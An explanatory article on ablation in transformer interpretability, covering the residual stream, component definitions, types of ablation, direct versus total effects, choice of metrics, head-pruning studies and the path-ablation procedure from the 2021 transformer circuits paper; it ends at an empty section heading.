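# Ablation: finding out which parts of a neural network matter by removing them

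## What a removable component is and what removing it measures

Ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. An experimenter overwrites the output of one part, often with zeros, runs the network again on the same input, and compares the result with the original run. If a language model normally continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" but gives a different answer after the change, the overwritten part contributed to the original answer. The name comes from medicine, where ablation means the removal of tissue, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) notes the parallel with standard methods in neuroscience. Machine learning engineers also use the term "ablation study" for leaving one ingredient out of a design and training a new model without it. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how existing models compute their answers,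 change only the values passing through the network during a run, without retraining it or altering its weights.

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, compute their predictions from a state that is a sum of vectors, and most of the model's parts each supply one or more terms of that sum. Ablation in transformers relies on this structure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of it, though it does not claim that the individual observations were new.

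### The transformer as a running sum

A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT-3, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, this was typically a list of 768 numbers; in large models it can run to tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier token positions to the present one, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on. McGrath and colleagues write this as

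zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where zₗ is the vector at some position after layer l, aₗ is the output of that layer's attention part and mₗ the output of its MLP block. The running sum z is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total.

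The stream itself computes nothing. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds the negative of that vector. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, clearing space in the stream for later use.

The sum also has a finer grain than the layer. An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, and each head performs three steps:

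1. It multiplies the stream xⱼ at every position j by a value matrix V, which gives a short value vector vⱼ = Vxⱼ, typically 64 numbers long.
2. It forms a weighted average of these, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, for the present position i. The weights Aᵢⱼ are the attention pattern.
3. It multiplies rᵢ by an output matrix O, which brings the result back to the full width of the stream.

The pattern A comes from a separate calculation that compares a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from each position j.

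Textbook accounts of the last step make the heads look entangled. They stack the result vectors of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix, as if that matrix blended the heads together. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into blocks, one per head. With 12 heads of 64 numbers each, the large matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, and each head's block takes 64 of the columns. A column only ever multiplies its own entry in the stacked vector, so

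[O₁ O₂ … O₁₂] · [r₁; r₂; …; r₁₂] = O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + O₁₂r₁₂

The stacked form runs faster on a chip, and the two compute the same function. Each head has its own output matrix and adds its own vector to the stream. Unrolled over all the layers, the final state at any position is

final stream = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

This is exact, apart from constant bias terms, so removing one term is a well-defined operation. Removing it can still change other terms, however. Heads in the same layer cannot affect one another, because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. But a head in layer 6 reads what layers 1 to 5 have written, so its output may change if one of those earlier terms is removed.

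### What counts as a component

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use "structured unit" for any component with an additive contribution to the stream that ablation can set to zero. They credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues but word it themselves. In effect, both definitions count a part of the model as a component if it adds its own vector to the stream and an experimenter can overwrite that vector alone, while every other part still computes its output by its usual rule.

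Whole attention layers and whole MLP blocks qualify as removable components. A single attention head also qualifies, by the block-splitting argument. For simplicity, Rushing and Nanda count the token embedding too.

An MLP block divides further into neurons. The block multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the outputs of that function by an output matrix. These outputs are the neurons' activations, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Multiplying by the output matrix scales each neuron's column of the matrix by its activation and adds up the scaled columns. Each neuron therefore contributes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, which depends on the input, so an experimenter can remove the neuron by setting its activation to zero.

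Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat neurons and singular directions as two cases of a more general unit, a fixed direction with a variable coefficient. Singular directions come from singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix in terms of perpendicular output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix stretches its input towards each. Applying it to an MLP's output matrix, or to the product OV of a head's output and value matrices, splits the component's output into a sum of coefficients times fixed vectors. For heads, the singular directions of OV have the advantage that, unlike the columns of O, they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The columns of O depend on that choice because nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes for a head's result vector. MLP neurons don't have this problem because the nonlinear function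 acts on each of them separately, which fixes the axes.

The finest units in common use are sparse autoencoder features, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists alongside neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained separately, that approximates one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If it approximates the output of an MLP block, each active feature adds its coefficient times its direction, and an experimenter can remove one by setting its coefficient to zero. A feature therefore passes the test, except that the approximation leaves an error, which the experimenter has to add back to keep the rest of the vector unchanged. The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's training, so a different training run may produce different features to remove.

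Several things that researchers intervene on do not qualify as removable components. A single coordinate of the residual stream does not qualify because many parts of the model write to it, and because rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

An attention pattern is not a removable component either, because it is a table of weights and adds nothing to the stream by itself. Researchers can still intervene on it. Elhage and colleagues run a model once to record its attention patterns, then run it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. This kind of experiment distinguishes between where a head takes information from and what it does with that information, whereas ablating the head destroys both.

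LayerNorm, or its simpler variant RMSNorm, rescales the stream before each layer and again before the unembedding. Most of LayerNorm is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, leaving only a division by one number. For RMSNorm, that number is the root mean square of the stream's entries. The divisor is not a term in the sum, but it depends on every term and scales them all equally. Removing a large term usually shrinks the divisor, which increases the contribution of the remaining terms. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of what they call self-repair to this effect.

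A path through several heads is harder to remove. When one head moves information that an earlier head has already moved, expanding the equations produces a term with its own combined attention pattern and matrix. Elhage and colleagues call this term a virtual attention head. It looks like any other component in the equations, but the model never computes it separately, so there is no stored vector to overwrite, and zeroing paths takes a special procedure with several runs.

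Some recent designs put the running sum itself under strain. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters that carry several residual streams in parallel. The update at each layer is

Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗFₗ(AₗXₗ)

where X holds all the streams, F is the attention or MLP computation, A combines the streams into one input, C distributes the output over them and B mixes them with one another. The output of F is still a vector that an experimenter can overwrite. It does not simply stay where it was put, though, since every later B remixes it. The model also computes A, B and C partly from the current state, so an ablation changes the mixing further down.

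*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a scheme that departs further from the plain sum, in which each sub-layer receives a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, with softmax weights that depend on the outputs themselves. In such a model, an output set to zero by ablation still takes up a share of the mixture, because a vector of zeros gets a score of zero and a softmax gives every score a positive weight.

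In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. They trained a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, froze the mixing matrices at their values from an undisturbed run, zeroed the streams two at a time and then restored one of each pair. With streams 0 and 2 zeroed, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the change in the model's predictions, and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. The gap was wider for streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 undid 82% and restoring stream 1 undid 67%. These percentages, averaged over layers, measure how far one stream can substitute for another. They do not measure what any head or block contributes, because every layer writes into every stream.

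### Ablation as an intervention

McGrath and colleagues describe ablation in the notation of causal inference. Let C be a component, C(x) the vector it produces on input x, and Y some measure of the model's output. Then

Y(x | do(C = v))

is the value Y takes on input x when the experimenter sets C to v, whatever C would otherwise have produced. In a diagram of the computation, the operation cuts every arrow leading into C and keeps every arrow leading out. All later parts of the model run as usual on the altered stream. For a single direction the experimenter overwrites only the coefficient and leaves the rest of the head or block alone. Neural networks suit this kind of analysis unusually well. An epidemiologist rarely knows the true causal diagram and can seldom intervene at will, whereas here every weight is known and any intervention takes one more run.

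What remains open is the choice of v. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give formal definitions of the main options:

| Type of ablation | The value v that replaces C(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The average of C over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample | C(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | C on a matched input that resembles x but lacks the relevant information |
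| Optimal | The constant vector that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss |

A competent model continues the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification. For counterfactual ablation, the matched input could be the same sentence with other, randomly chosen names. The replacement vector then still carries what the two sentences share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, and lacks only the identity of the original names. The other four methods insert a value that carries no information about the particular prompt, but a mean can still carry information about the task. If every sentence in the reference set is about people handing things over, the average output will preserve what those sentences have in common.

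Labels vary from paper to paper. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for replacements taken from a matched prompt, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Li and Janson reserve the term for random draws, which is the clearer usage. Zero is the simplest replacement but the hardest to justify, because nothing in training makes it a neutral value for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) raises the usual concern that zeroing even an irrelevant component may push later ones off-distribution, into an internal state that does not arise when the model runs normally. How much the choice of replacement matters has to be tested experimentally.

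### Direct and total effect

A component can raise the logit of the right answer in two ways. The unembedding matrix may convert the component's vector directly into a higher score for that token, or later components may read the vector and write something that raises the score. The direct effect includes only the first, while the total effect includes both.

In the notation above, the total effect of an ablation is

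Y(x | do(C = v)) − Y(x)

with every later component recomputed. For the direct effect, the experimenter sets C to v and also holds all the other components at the values they had in the ordinary run. Because the logits are a linear function of the stream once the normalising divisor is fixed, this second quantity needs no ablation run. One takes the difference between v and C(x), divides it by the recorded divisor, and multiplies by the unembedding weights for the token in question (with the learned gains of the normalisation layer folded in).

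A small example with invented figures shows how the two come apart. The right token has a logit of 2.0, built up from four contributions, and the experimenter zeroes head A:

| Contribution to the right token's logit | Ordinary run | After zeroing head A |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Head A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Final MLP block | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.8 |

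Removing head A's own contribution should lower the logit by 0.5. The logit falls by only 0.2 because head B and the MLP block together now contribute 0.3 more. Rushing and Nanda use the same totals to illustrate their measure of self-repair, which is the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect: −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation result alone therefore understates head A's contribution by more than half.

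Conversely, removing a component can change the output even if the component has no direct effect on it. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it. An induction head can find the right place only because a head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it. That earlier head may have no direct effect on the final logit, but removing it still breaks the copying. More generally, a component acting at an earlier token can affect the prediction at the last token only through at least one later attention head, because only attention heads move information between positions.

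Ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. This is the right measure for asking whether the model needs the component, but it is a poor guide to how much the component was contributing before it was removed.

### The choice of metric

Y is still undefined, and the effect of the same ablation can look large or negligible depending on what the experimenter measures. In a simplified version of the Mary and John example, the model considers only these two names, and some component adds 1.5 to the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The experimenter removes this component on two prompts, one where the model strongly favours the right answer and one where it favours it only slightly.

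| Metric | Strong preference | Slight preference |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 → 1.5 | 1.0 → −0.5 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 95% → 82% | 73% → 38% |
| Loss (negative log probability of "Mary") | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.31 → 0.97 |
| Top answer | Mary → Mary | Mary → John |

The component contributed the same amount both times, but only the logit difference shows this. Measured by accuracy, the component appears to contribute nothing on the left and everything on the right, where its contribution happened to keep the model above the threshold.

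Because the stream is a sum and the logits are very nearly linear in it, a component's effect is naturally measured as an amount added to a logit difference rather than as a change in percentage points. Probabilities near 0% or 100% severely distort the size of an effect. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token whose probability rises only from 99% to 99.9999%, which requires its logit to go up by 9.22. The logit difference also cancels out anything that raises both names equally, so it ignores components that only establish that a name comes next. For these reasons Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when metrics disagree. However, an ablation that damages the model indiscriminately will also drive the difference towards zero, and from the difference alone that looks the same as the loss of a component that distinguished Mary from John. Checking the two logits separately helps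 to tell these cases apart.

Loss is the better choice when there is no single pair of answers to compare. Li and Janson define a component's importance as the rise in average loss when it is ablated, and they measure the loss against the intact model's predictions instead of the correct labels. This matters because some components make the correct answer less likely, and removing one of them improves a score based on labels. Li and Janson's measure counts every departure from the intact model's predictions as damage, even one that makes the output more accurate.

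Probability can miss such opposing components for a different reason: once the probability of the right answer is near zero, it can hardly fall any further. The metric can also change which part of a prompt appears to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL that overwrote the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, at every token position. With the same model and intervention, the ratio expressing the importance of the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

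## Zeroing attention heads one at a time in translation models and BERT

A year before the transformer appeared, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from image classifiers without retraining them. They used two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One was a 15-layer version of VGG, a design in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Deleting any of its layers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The other was a residual network of 110 layers, arranged in 54 blocks that each add their output to a running sum, as the layers of a transformer do. Deleting a block there meant replacing

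yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) with yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁

which is a zero ablation of fᵢ. Performance hardly changed, except for a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image.

Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by expanding the sum. Data can pass through each block or skip it, so n blocks create 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one block closes half of them. VGG has a single route, which any deletion breaks. The number of routes doesn't show how much each one contributes. In a further experiment, though, deleting ten blocks left only about one route in a thousand, and the error rate stayed around 0.2, where guessing would give 0.9. After one deletion, the later blocks of a residual network receive a sum that lacks one term out of many, so their input is still roughly what it was in training. In VGG, the next layer receives something quite unlike its usual input.

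### A mask on every head

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied this kind of test to attention heads. Their first model translates English into French, using an encoder to process the English sentence and a decoder to write the French one. Both use self-attention, and the decoder also uses encoder-decoder attention to read the encoder's output. Each of these three kinds of attention has six layers of 16 heads, which makes 288 heads in total. Their second model is BERT, an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

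In both models they multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξₕ:

attention output = Σₕ ξₕ · Attₕ(x)

Here Attₕ(x) is the vector that head h adds to the stream. The model is unchanged when every ξₕ is 1, and setting one ξₕ to 0 zero-ablates head h.

The mask has to act before the layer adds its heads together, which is easy to program wrongly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's finished output. Every head can write to every coordinate of that output, so the slice contained a little of each head. In GPT-2 small, the effects Huang measured with this code correlated at only 0.057 with the correctly measured ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

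### Removing one head, and all but one

Michel and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human reference translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, only eight changed the score significantly when removed alone (p < 0.01), and four of those eight raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24. Removing a single head from BERT also changed accuracy little in most cases. The effects of removing each head on the usual test data and on data from other domains had a correlation above 0.5, so the results were not specific to one test set.

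Michel and colleagues called most heads "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification is needed because each measurement left the other 287 heads in place. The researchers therefore also tried removing all but one head from a layer. The table gives the change in BLEU when a layer keeps only its best head.

| Type of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
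|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Encoder-decoder attention | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

In BERT no layer lost more than 0.96% accuracy, and none of the changes was significant. These figures somewhat understate the loss, because the experimenters chose the best head on the same data they used for scoring. When they chose it on separate data, none of BERT's layers had a significant loss, but half of the translation model's did, and the loss in its last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 points.

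This test still disturbs only one layer at a time. To measure the effect of removing heads across layers, Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads by estimated importance and removed them cumulatively, 10% at each step. The translation model tolerated the loss of about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40%, and beyond that performance fell sharply. Encoder-decoder attention was the most sensitive to pruning, and removing more than 60% of its heads ruined the translations. When they pruned only the encoder's self-attention, the model still scored around 30 BLEU with a fifth of those heads left.

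A score of 30 is respectable, but it is six points below the intact model's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 88 of the 96 encoder heads do nothing. Many losses too small to detect individually may add up, or several heads may do the same job, so that performance drops only once enough of them are removed.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) contains a clear case where removing heads together lowers accuracy by more than the sum of their individual losses. The experiment zeroed four heads in the first layer of a transformer and measured accuracy on a probe task. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% and 59.6%, a total loss of 36.6 percentage points. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points to 15.1%, close to the 12.9% left after zeroing all 16 heads in the layer. Anyone who had tested only the first of these heads would have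 seen a loss of about one point and had little reason to test further. Finding out which of the four heads compensate for which would require removing them in pairs and threes.

### Which heads survive learned pruning

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models at the same time and let training choose the heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and continued training an already finished model on a new objective:

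translation loss + λ · (expected number of open gates)

A plain count of open gates has no useful gradient, so they drew each gate at random from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones, and trained the distribution's parameters. The gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, and raising λ closed more of them.

For English to Russian, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the score by 0.15 BLEU on the standard WMT data. On film subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, the model stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model with only four heads left.

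Most of the surviving heads had roles recognisable from their attention patterns. Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring token, either the previous or the next, at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed grammatical relations. The best of these in the WMT model found a verb's direct object in 78% of cases, while a rule that always picked the object's most common relative position was right in 41%. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest word in the sentence. A model cut down to 17 encoder heads still had heads for all of these functions.

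This is strong evidence that the recognisable functions are useful for translation, but weaker evidence about the heads that disappeared. Voita and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder's weights while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from the others. They saw some functions "drift" to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntax as well. This retraining probably explains much of the difference from Michel and colleagues' result, where removing a similar share of encoder heads without retraining lowered the score by about six points, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and target language. Learned pruning shows how few heads a network needs after retraining, whereas ablation measures how much the existing network relies on a head.

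### Estimating an ablation from the gradient

Measuring every head separately requires a pass over the test data for each one. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) calls such exhaustive measurement the "oracle" and treats it as too expensive for practical use. Michel and colleagues ranked their heads with a cheaper estimate, equivalent to one from that work. It treats the mask as a continuous variable and asks how quickly the loss L changes as ξₕ moves away from 1. By a first-order Taylor expansion,

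L(ξₕ = 0) − L(ξₕ = 1) ≈ −∂L/∂ξₕ = −Attₕ(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂Attₕ(x)

Apart from its sign, the right-hand side is the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss at that output. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute it for all heads. A head's importance score is the average absolute value of this product over many inputs. Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others would score near zero. Using the absolute value may partly explain why pruning by the estimated scores preserved performance better than pruning by the measured single-head effects.

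The approximation extends the loss in a straight line from the current value of the mask, so it is inaccurate where the loss curves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than its logit for "John", and that one head directly contributes 6 to this difference. The probability of "Mary" is 98.2%, so the loss is nearly flat, with a slope of only 0.018 per logit. The estimated rise in loss from removing the head is therefore 6 × 0.018 ≈ 0.11. When the head is actually removed, the difference falls to −2 and the loss rises by 2.11, about twenty times the estimate.

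Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found the same problem inside attention. They used the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing activations with those from a second prompt. This takes far less computation than testing each activation separately, since a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. But when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its query or key barely move that weight, so the gradient is small even if a large change would move it. They corrected this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the rest of the model. The estimate can also fail when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, because a small error in either can then make the estimate far too small. Kramár and colleagues recommend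 using the gradient to shortlist components and then running the real intervention on those. They also test random groups of the remaining components to put a limit on what the estimate may have missed.

A small effect from removing one head does not show that the head is idle. If two heads supply the same information and the model needs only one copy, the gradient for each head and the true effect of removing it are both close to zero. Only removing both reveals their role. Self-repair can also mask a head's removal, as when later heads known as backup heads take over, and accuracy may be too coarse to register the loss. Huang measured GPT-2 small's accuracy at 99.5% on completing repeated word sequences, where the model could lose confidence without a drop in accuracy, and at 0% on simple additions, where no ablation could reduce it. BLEU can also miss a loss of confidence, because it scores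 only the words that the model finally chose.

### Heads and layers in larger language models

The models of 2019 were small, and most later language models have only a decoder. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) applied learned gates to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike Voita and colleagues, they froze the models' weights, so no head could be trained to take over another's function. They fitted the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to stay open and once with a slight pressure to close. They counted a head as helping the task if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close.

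They repeated this with ten random seeds, and the results varied widely. On syntax tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads helped in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. Results on mathematics tasks were more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads helping in every run. Evidently, many different subsets of heads can support the same task, and whether a head matters depends on which others are active.

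Some small groups of heads are nevertheless hard to replace. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zeroed heads in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Removing five well-chosen heads reduced performance on a task such as mathematics or programming by up to 60% but had little effect on unrelated tasks. They found these heads by zeroing random subsets and fitting a sparse linear regression to the resulting scores, which took up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing every head. The regression assumes that the effects of different heads add up, so it could miss two heads that each compensate when the other is removed.

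Large models can lose many attention heads with little effect on accuracy. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tested a model with 1,920 heads on mathematics problems and found no significant change in accuracy after removing 128 heads, and only a small drop after removing 256. Removing 512 heads chosen for their attention patterns cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, and removing 512 other heads cut it to 37%.

As with attention heads, a model can often lose a whole layer with little harm, yet depend on that layer in ways that removing it alone doesn't reveal. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 layers of LLaMA-2-7B and found 21 whose individual removal raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.5. The first layer is usually an exception. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues,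 2026) found that transformers depend most heavily on their early layers. Losses also compound when several layers are removed. In GPT-2 Medium, *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing three layers singly raises perplexity by 5.1%, 5.4% and 6.5%, a sum of 17%, while removing them together raises it by 22.3%.

Perplexity and multiple-choice tests can also hide damage to particular abilities. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Summaries of news articles mostly stayed good, but scores on mathematics and programming collapsed when certain layers were removed, and these layers differed from model to model. To test whether the models had merely lost the ability to write long answers, the researchers posed problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and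 checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still greatly reduced accuracy. Removing layer 23 from Qwen made it write code with unbalanced parentheses much more often.

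## The 2021 transformer circuits paper: zeroing paths instead of heads

Ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues devised a way to remove these indirect contributions separately. Besides its additive account of the residual stream, their paper offers a single ablation procedure, in a short section called "Term Importance Analysis", and no general theory of ablation. The procedure removes paths, which are routes that information can take from an input token to the output through particular heads.

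Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and worked out what the heads do by multiplying their weight matrices together. They used ablation only to check one conclusion they had drawn from the weights of a two-layer model.

### Expanding the model into paths

Once its attention pattern is fixed, a head is a linear function of the stream, since all it does is take weighted averages of vectors and multiply them by matrices. Let e stand for the embeddings of all the tokens, H₁ for the combined action of the first layer's heads and H₂ for that of the second layer's. Leaving LayerNorm aside, the first layer turns e into (1 + H₁)e, and the second layer multiplies the result by (1 + H₂). Multiplying out the brackets gives

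final stream = (1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)e = e + H₁e + H₂e + H₂H₁e

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. Veit and colleagues had counted routes through image classifiers in a similar way. The output here splits exactly into one term per route, but the output of those classifiers does not, because their blocks are non-linear.

The term e is the direct path, on which a token's embedding reaches the unembedding matrix without passing through any head. It depends only on the current token, so it can at most contribute a guess based on which tokens tend to follow that one. It often covers pairs that general grammar rules wouldn't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

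H₁e and H₂e together contain 24 single-head terms, because each layer has 12 heads. In each term, one head copies information from an earlier token to the current one, which changes the scores for the next token. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind". Because a head's attention pattern and output matrix work separately, the head cannot treat every combination of three words individually. Elhage and colleagues found that a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

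The last term, H₂H₁e, contains the virtual heads, in which a second-layer head passes on what a first-layer head has already moved. There are 144 of them, one for each pairing of a first-layer head with a second-layer head. If A₁ and A₂ are the two attention patterns, the combined pattern is A₂A₁ and the combined matrix is (O₂V₂)(O₁V₁). For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no heads that attended two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already serve that purpose.

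The number of virtual heads grows quickly with depth. Six layers of 12 heads contain 72 ordinary heads but 2,160 virtual heads made of two ordinary ones, and the full expansion has 13⁶ terms, about 4.8 million. Elhage and colleagues also point out that an ordinary head is large for a small job, such as carrying forward whether a text is in the first or the third person. A model might use virtual heads for such jobs instead, since they add no parameters.

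"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first looked at the weights of its two-layer model to find out whether the model used virtual heads, in which the second head's values draw on the first head's output. It multiplied the matrices of each pair of heads and compared the size of the product with that for random matrices of the same shape. A large product would mean that the second head reads from the part of the residual stream that the first one writes to. The paper found no pair in which the second head's values drew significantly on the first head's output. However, the 144 virtual heads could still matter in total even if each was negligible, and the weights alone could not rule this out.

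### Removing all paths of a given length

Since a virtual head has no stored output to overwrite, an experimenter might run the expanded equation term by term, but the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. Elhage and colleagues instead run the ordinary model several times and feed each run with outputs from the one before:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns forced on every head. Save the output that each head computes, but add a vector of zeros to the stream in its place. Record the loss.
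3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add to the stream the output saved for that head in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 to admit longer paths, and take the differences between successive losses.

In step 2 nothing is added to the stream, so every head reads only the embeddings e, and the recorded loss is that of the direct path alone. The saved outputs are H₁e and H₂e, the single-head terms. Step 3 adds them to the stream, so the second-layer heads now read H₁e as well, and the outputs saved in this run include H₂H₁e. The next run adds those too. In a two-layer model this completes the sum and reproduces the ordinary run. Each further layer would require one more repetition.

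Suppose that each vector in a model is a single number, the input is 1, and each of two layers has one head. The first head multiplies what it reads by 0.5, the second multiplies what it reads by 0.4, and each adds the result to what it read. With nothing ablated, the output is 1 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1.

| Run | Head 1 reads | Head 2 reads | Saved outputs | Added to the stream | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
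| Zeros added | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| First repetition | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Second repetition | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 2.1 |

The direct path contributes 1, the two single-head terms together contribute 0.9, and the virtual head contributes the remaining 0.2, which is 0.5 × 0.4. Ordinary ablation cannot isolate the virtual head's contribution with one removal, because zeroing either head also removes the virtual head. Zeroing head 1 therefore lowers the output by 0.7, and zeroing head 2 lowers it by 0.6. These losses add up to 1.3, but zeroing both heads together lowers the output by only 1.1.

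The real experiment compares losses instead of outputs, which makes the result harder to interpret. Loss is not a linear function of the logits, so the value of a term depends on which terms are already in the sum. The procedure always adds short paths first, so if an ordinary head and a virtual head supply the same information, the improvement is attributed to the ordinary head and the virtual head appears to add nothing. The published steps also fix only the attention patterns. Unless the experimenter fixes LayerNorm's divisor as well, each new set of terms will rescale the ones already present. Later work on tracing circuits often freezes both.

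In the two-layer model, virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly once the single-head terms were included. Elhage and colleagues then separated the single-head terms by layer and found that those from the second layer mattered more. They concluded that anyone trying to understand this model should focus on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer, but they expected that virtual heads might well matter more in larger models.

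The ablation proved unexpectedly useful when, after publication, the team discovered a bug in the software that had measured how strongly pairs of heads interact. The corrected plot showed more interaction than the original, including that two of the second-layer heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The weight measurements that had first suggested that virtual heads do little in this model therefore needed revision. The bug affected only that plot, so the ablation was still sound evidence for that conclusion.

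### What frozen patterns leave out

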